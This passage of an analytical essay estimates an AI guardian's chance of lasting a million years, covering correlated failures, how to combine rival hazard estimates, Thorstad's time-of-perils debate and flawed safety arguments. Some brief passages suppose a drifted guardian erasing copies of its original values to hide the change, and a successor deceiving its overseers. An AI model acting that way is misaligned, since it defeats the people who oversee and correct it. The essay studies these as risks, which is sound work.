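Adding up separate hazards also leaves out how one failure can lead to another. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees. That would normally have been a local problem, but a software fault had silenced the alarms in a control room, so the operators didn't know how serious it was. The failures spread, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Separate records of trees, cables and alarm software would not have revealed that risk.

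A guardian could fail in the same way. Suppose it could survive either a hardware crisis or a serious error of judgement, but not both in the same year. Suppose also that each happens in one year out of 1,000. If the two are unrelated, they will coincide about once in a million years. If one hardware crisis in ten causes an error of judgement, perhaps because the guardian suspends its checks to save computing power, they will coincide about once in 10,000 years.

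A change of purpose could also make the storage estimate worthless, because that estimate comes from disks that nobody is trying to erase. A guardian whose purpose had changed would be able to erase every copy of its original values, and it would have a reason to, since any surviving copy could expose the change.

A guardian's organisation could also make its parts fail together. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution with a complex goal might let one central system interpret the goal, while other systems check that everyone follows that interpretation. This would prevent its parts from developing conflicting interpretations and fighting each other. But a mistake by the central system would affect every part at once, so they propose several interpreters that settle their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

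Some failures have no precedent among institutions, organisms or machines. For example, a guardian might design a successor that no human or older AI system could understand, and the successor might deceive them all. If a forecaster leaves out such failures because there are no data, that in effect sets their hazard to zero. It would be more honest to give them their own row and admit that its number comes from argument and judgement.

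Smaller AI systems could eventually provide some of the missing data. Roth and Tolbert show that the reference class problem becomes much easier when forecasters make many predictions at once. Suppose two hospital models both get the average readmission rate right but disagree about thousands of patients. Doctors can count how many of those patients return to hospital and find out that at least one model is wrong.

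Researchers could test these comparisons on AI systems that run charities, investment funds or water supplies, though not on a single guardian. Suppose 1,000 AI systems each ran a charity for ten years. A forecaster who thought they would change their purpose at a rate of 1 in 100 a year would expect about 95 to do so, while one who trusted error correction would expect almost none. The result would show which comparison was better for young systems with limited power. But even if none of the 1,000 changed its purpose, researchers could conclude from the rule of three only that the yearly hazard was probably below about 1 in 3,300. That limit is still more than 2,800 times too high for a guardian that has to last a million years.

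## How should the competing estimates be combined?

The comparisons with empires, mammal species and data storage put an AI guardian's chance of lasting a million years at 10^−1457, 73% and 99%, respectively. Their average, 57%, is meaningless because the empire and species figures are rival estimates for the whole guardian, so at most one can be right, and the 99% is only the chance of avoiding data loss.

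Competing estimates of a hazard must be combined differently from hazards that act at the same time, as Amer and Long (2026) explain in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*. If a hard disk belongs to one of several groups with different failure rates, and we don't know which, its chance of survival is the average of the groups' survival probabilities. If a disk can fail from several independent causes, the hazards add. Over a million years, the average depends mostly on the lowest hazard, while the sum depends mostly on the highest.

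### Averaging over rival estimates

Suppose a forecaster doesn't know how long a guardian would last, and divides her belief among three constant hazard rates. The weights below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 1 million years | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As fragile as an empire | 50% | 1 in 300 | 10^−1448 | effectively 0 |
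| As durable as a short-lived mammal species | 30% | 1 in 1 million | 37% | 11% |
| Far more durable than a typical species | 20% | 1 in 100 million | 99% | 20% |

Her overall chance is the sum of the last column, about 31%, and almost all of it comes from the two safer hypotheses. It would still be 31% if empires were ten times as durable, so it hardly matters here whether the average empire lasted 220 years or 298. Her weights matter much more. If she put 90% on the empire's hazard, 9% on a hazard of 1 in a million and 1% on a hazard of 1 in 100 million, her overall chance would fall to about 4%.

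A forecaster who assigns more than a 10% probability to the guardian having an empire's hazard rate can't reach a 90% chance of success, however low the other rates she considers. Even if she ruled out the empire's rate, she would have to assign about 86% to a hazard rate of 1 in 100 million to reach 90%.

The 31% describes her uncertainty, not a property of the guardian. If people built ten guardians to the same design, she should think there is a 50% chance that all ten would fail within a few thousand years and a 20% chance that nearly all would last the full million, rather than expect about three of them to last.

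### Why not average the hazards?

Averaging the hazards first and then calculating one survival probability may seem simpler. The weighted average is about 1 in 600 a year, which gives a 10^−724 chance of lasting a million years. Because the hazards differ so much in size, someone might average their logarithms instead, which gives a hazard of about 1 in 43,500 a year and about a 1 in 10 billion chance of lasting that long.

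Both shortcuts replace the three hypotheses with a single hazard that the forecaster doesn't believe in. She thinks the hazard might be 1 in 300 or 1 in a million, but she gives no weight to 1 in 43,500. Under the rules of probability, she should work out the chance of survival under each hypothesis, multiply it by the chance that the hypothesis is true, and add the results.

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) compare this rule with several others and work out when each is correct. Averaging probabilities is right when we don't know which of several cases applies. Multiplying the odds is right when two reports start from the same prior belief and use independent evidence. Averaging the logarithms of the odds is right in some other situations, such as when both reports repeat the same evidence. Averaging the logarithms of hazards could similarly make sense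 if three historians had studied the same chronicles and made different errors in estimating one empire's hazard. But the forecaster's three hazards come from different accounts of what a guardian is, so they aren't rough measurements of one number.

Averaging probabilities and averaging their log odds give similar results when the probabilities are ordinary. For reports of 30% and 80%, the plain average is 55%, and Tammet and colleagues get 57% by averaging the log odds. With extreme probabilities, the results can differ enormously. Suppose nine forecasters give a guardian a 90% chance and a tenth gives it 10^−1457. The plain average is 81%, but averaging the log odds gives about 10^−145 because the tenth forecast outweighs the other nine.

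A scoring rule shows how confident that tenth person would need to be. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the logarithmic score, the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gave the guardian a 10^−1457 chance of lasting would score 0.37 points more than one who gave it 31% if the guardian failed, but about 3,354 points less if it lasted. A forecaster who wanted a good score should choose 10^−1457 over 31% only if she thought the true chance was below about 1 in 9,000.

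Economists face the same problem when they value benefits that are centuries away, such as a cooler climate. They discount a future benefit by the interest that money could earn in the meantime, but nobody knows what interest rates will be that far ahead. Weitzman (1998) argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* that we should average what a future dollar is worth today under each possible rate, rather than average the rates. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%, with continuous compounding. A benefit of $1 million in 400 years is then worth about $9,200 today, nearly all of it from the 1% case. At the average rate of 4%, it would be worth 11 cents.

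The economist Christian Gollier pointed out that the opposite seems to follow if we average the future value of money invested today, because the highest rate then dominates. Gollier and Weitzman (2009) resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* by showing that both methods give the same answer once they allow for how much an extra dollar would matter to people in each case. The resulting rate falls towards the lowest possible one. The puzzle arises from moving money between dates, so it doesn't affect survival probabilities.

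Weitzman's argument also works for hazards. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* cites a result by Sozou about people who store something valuable and don't know how likely they are to lose it. If *k* is the average hazard and smaller hazards are more likely than larger ones in a particular way (an exponential distribution), the chance of survival to time *t* is

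1/(1 + *kt*)

Someone whose average estimate of the hazard was 1 in 300 a year would then give a guardian a 1 in 3,334 chance of lasting a million years, although she thought there was only a 0.03% chance that the hazard was below 1 in a million a year. If she were certain that the hazard was exactly 1 in 300, she would put the chance of lasting that long at 10^−1448. The survival curve for the uncertain estimate has the same shape as Gott's version of the Lindy effect.

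### What 3,000 years of service would show

If the guardian kept working, the forecaster would learn something about which hypothesis was true. The table shows how her beliefs would change.

| Years without failure | Weight on 1 in 300 | Weight on 1 in 1 million | Weight on 1 in 100 million | Her estimate of next year's hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1 in 600 |
| 300 | 27% | 44% | 29% | 1 in 1,100 |
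| 1,000 | 3% | 58% | 39% | 1 in 8,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.005% | 60% | 40% | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1 million | effectively 0 | 36% | 64% | 1 in 2.7 million |

After 3,000 years she could almost rule out the empire's hazard, and her estimate of the guardian's chance of lasting another million years would have doubled to about 62%. But she would have learned almost nothing about which of the two lower hazards was right. A guardian with a hazard of 1 in a million would survive 3,000 years 99.7% of the time, and one with a hazard of 1 in 100 million would nearly always survive, so her weights on the two would still be three to two. The guardian would have to run for about 3 million years without failing before its record favoured the lower hazard by 20 to 1.

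Hard disks show the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Amer and Long analysed about 2 million disk-years of records, but only 2% of that time came from disks more than eight years old. Models that gave similar forecasts for the next three years differed by up to 18 percentage points on the chance of a disk lasting fifteen years.

Her estimate of the yearly hazard also falls more than 2,000-fold over 3,000 years, although the guardian hasn't become any safer. The same thing happened to the average hazard in the mix of fragile and sturdy firms. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) notes that the average hazard in a mixture of two constant hazards keeps falling towards the lower one.

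Pooled failure records can easily make units seem to improve with age when they don't. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes the statistician Proschan's study of air conditioners on 17 Boeing 720 aircraft. No single plane's failures showed a significant trend. When he pooled the records, an air conditioner seemed less likely to fail the longer it had run since its last failure, because the pool mixed good units with bad ones. A newer analysis of the same data found that failures became slightly more frequent over time. A guardian's operators could similarly see their estimate of its risk of failure fall while the guardian was slowly getting worse.

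### Adding dangers that act together

Now suppose we know that the guardian faces three separate dangers each year: a 1 in a billion chance of losing its stored data, a 1 in a million chance of a common-cause failure, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of goal drift. These figures are also invented. The guardian has to avoid all three dangers, so its total hazard is the sum of the three chances, about 1 in 9,900 a year. Its chance of lasting a million years is about 10^−44.

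| Change to the design | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|
| None | 10^−44 |
| Storage never fails | 10^−44 |
| Common-cause failure never happens | 10^−43 |
| Goal drift falls to 1 in 1 million a year | 14% |
| Goal drift never happens | 37% |
| Goal drift and common-cause failure each fall to 1 in 20 million a year | 90% |

Perfect storage would not noticeably extend an AI guardian's lifespan. To extend it, engineers would have to reduce goal drift first, and once drift was as rare as common-cause failure, they would have to reduce both.

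It would be a mistake to average the three survival probabilities, which gives 46%. That average would be right for a guardian that faced only one of the dangers, picked at random at the start. The opposite mistake is to add the hazards of rival hypotheses. In the forecaster's case, this would give a total hazard of about 1 in 300, which assumes that the guardian faces the hazards of an empire and a species at the same time.

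Adding hazards also assumes that the dangers are independent. Amer and Long point out that disk records can't confirm this, because each disk fails only once and its record doesn't give the physical cause. A guardian's record would be even less informative, because there might be only one guardian and one failure.

### Doubts that rise and fall together

A guardian would face several dangers, and we wouldn't know the hazard of any of them, so we would need both to add hazards and to average over our uncertainty. The safest method is to describe complete scenarios, add the hazards within each one, and then average the survival probabilities across scenarios.

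The order in which we average over our doubts and multiply the survival chances matters, because our doubts about different dangers may be connected. Suppose a guardian could fail in ten ways, and for each we think the hazard is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000 a year, which would almost certainly be fatal within a million years, or 1 in 100 million. If the ten doubts are unrelated, all ten hazards must separately turn out to be low, and the guardian's chance of lasting a million years is about 1 in 1,100. If the doubts all depend on one question, such as whether its builders solved alignment, the hazards are either all low or all high, and its chance is about 45%.

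A good set of scenarios would group the dangers that share a cause and keep the others separate. Good alignment, for example, might well prevent both goal drift and a harmful choice of successor. A pessimist who lists many such dangers and treats each as independent can make success look hopeless. But an optimist would be wrong to assume that solving alignment would solve everything else, because it wouldn't stop an asteroid or a software fault that disabled every copy.

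### Will the risk ever fall low enough?

The forecaster's 31% depends on assigning half her probability to very low hazards. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* challenges that kind of optimism. It discusses humanity's overall risk of extinction, which a guardian would have to reduce and then keep low.

Thorstad begins with a model in which every century is equally valuable and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. The expected future is then worth (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries. That is four centuries if the risk is 20% a century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1%. People who think the risk is high now can therefore expect a long future only if they also think the risk will soon fall. Thorstad calls this pair of claims the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase from the astronomer Carl Sagan.

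Two conditions have to hold for this hypothesis to make much difference. The dangerous period has to be short, and the risk afterwards has to be very low. Thorstad calculates what it would be worth to cut this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%:

- If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01% a century, the cut is worth 160 centuries of human life.
- If the risk falls only to 1% a century, the cut is worth 1.6 centuries.
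- If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is worth about a tenth of a century under either assumption, because humanity would almost certainly die out before reaching safety.

Even a risk of 0.01% a century, the lowest he considers for later periods, would be too high for a guardian. At that rate, about 1 in a million a year, a guardian would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall and finds each too weak. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. For example, if all countries united, their shared government would care about everyone's survival. But some countries already contain more than 5% of the world's people, so extinction could matter at most about 20 times as much to the shared government as it does to theirs, which is far less than the change required.

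Leopold Aschenbrenner developed an economic model in which richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad replies that the risk in the model comes from consumption, whereas most pessimists worry about new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although every country would prefer others to pay.

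Settling other planets would protect humanity from a single asteroid or volcano. But Thorstad doubts that a few settlers on Mars would stop a hostile superintelligence that had taken over Earth.

None of this directly refutes the case for a guardian, because Thorstad sets that possibility aside. But it does show that if new technology keeps creating new dangers, the guardian's defences have to improve at least as fast for the whole million years.

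*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad's work, replies that assuming a constant risk makes sense only if we are sure of it. The *Stern Review*, a British government report on climate change, assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. This rate implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000, even though it sounds reasonable for a single year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calls these figures much too pessimistic and suggests that we could reasonably assign a 5% or 10% chance to something, perhaps a benign singleton, securing our long-term survival.

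The critique also uses Owen Cotton-Barratt's distinction between state risks, which last as long as a situation does, and transition risks, which we face only once. Nuclear war is mostly a state risk, while the creation of superintelligence may be mostly a transition risk. If building a guardian carried a single 30% risk of disaster and no risk afterwards, its chance of success would be 70%. If the same 30% risk recurred every century for a million years, the chance would be about 10^−1549.

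A small chance of lasting safety is enough to change Thorstad's result. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the risk is 0.01% a century from now on, and a 95% chance that it stays at 20%. The expected future is then about 504 centuries, and about 500 of those centuries come from the 5% chance.

This reply is a good reason to take lasting safety seriously, but it isn't a forecast that a guardian would succeed, since accepting the 5% still leaves a 95% chance of no lasting safety. The expected length of the future is also nearly proportional to the chosen probability. At 0.5% it falls to 54 centuries, and at 1 in 100,000 the chance of lasting safety adds only about a tenth of a century. When a reader asked why the figure was 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, the critique's author called it a subjective judgement, but was fairly confident that 0.5% would be too low.

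Thorstad's objections show that several arguments for lasting safety are weak, but not that lasting safety is nearly impossible, which he would need to show to justify a negligible probability. His critics haven't justified 5% either, and they would need a much higher figure to predict that a guardian would last.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Even if engineers one day presented a detailed argument that a guardian's hazard is only 1 in 100 million a year, we couldn't use that number as our own estimate, because the argument might contain a mistake.

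Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. If *X* is a catastrophe and *A* means that the argument about its risk is sound, then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe (*X*) if the report's argument is sound (*A*). Suppose a report puts this probability at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over 1 in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

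This is the same averaging rule, with "the argument is flawed" as one of the hypotheses. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the engineers are wrong, and that the guardian's hazard would then be 1 in 10,000 a year. Its risk of failing rises from 1 in 100 million to about 1 in 200,000 in the first year, and from 1% to about 6% over a million years. A 10% chance of a fatal flaw would by itself equal the total risk of failure the guardian is allowed.

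Flawed arguments are common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. They divide the possible errors into three kinds:

- The theory can be wrong. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within.
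- The theory can be right while the model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium, so a bomb that they expected to yield 4 to 8 megatons yielded 15.
- The calculation can contain a slip. Studies of hospitals suggest that staff get 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though a patient's life may depend on them.

One of their examples is a particle collider at Brookhaven in the United States. Physicists had argued that the chance of its producing a particle that could destroy the Earth was below 1 in 500 million a year. The argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. It was in fact flawed, because it used the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the fact that nobody could have lived to observe the Earth's destruction.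 The collider had been running for five years before anyone noticed. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the mistake did no harm.

An argument for a guardian's safety would probably be much longer. If it had 1,000 steps, with the same chance of error at each, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 9.5%, though not every mistake would make the argument fail.

One objection is that a mistake could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. Ord and colleagues agree that this can happen, but an estimate already close to zero can hardly fall further. The same reasoning applies to the estimate from empires, which puts the guardian's chance of success at 10^−1457, so a possible flaw in that argument raises the chance. Neither an engineer's proof nor a list of empires can justify such extreme confidence, because either argument could be flawed.

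*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10^−40. That figure may be correct if the physics is right, but the chance that the physics is wrong must be far greater than 10^−40.

Using several independent arguments can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. Besides the theory that tiny black holes evaporate, the collider's safety case includes evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars. Cosmic rays would have produced similar black holes in these stars, which still exist. If two arguments for a guardian's safety each had a 5% chance of being flawed, and the flaws were unrelated, the chance that both were flawed would be 0.25%.

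Arguments can share a flaw, just as copies of a guardian can. Engineers might support their case for a guardian with a mathematical proof, a thousand years of simulated service and a direct reading of its goals. All three could assume that its builders had correctly written down what it should protect. If there were a 3% chance that the builders hadn't, more arguments relying on the same assumption could not bring the chance of a flaw below 3%.
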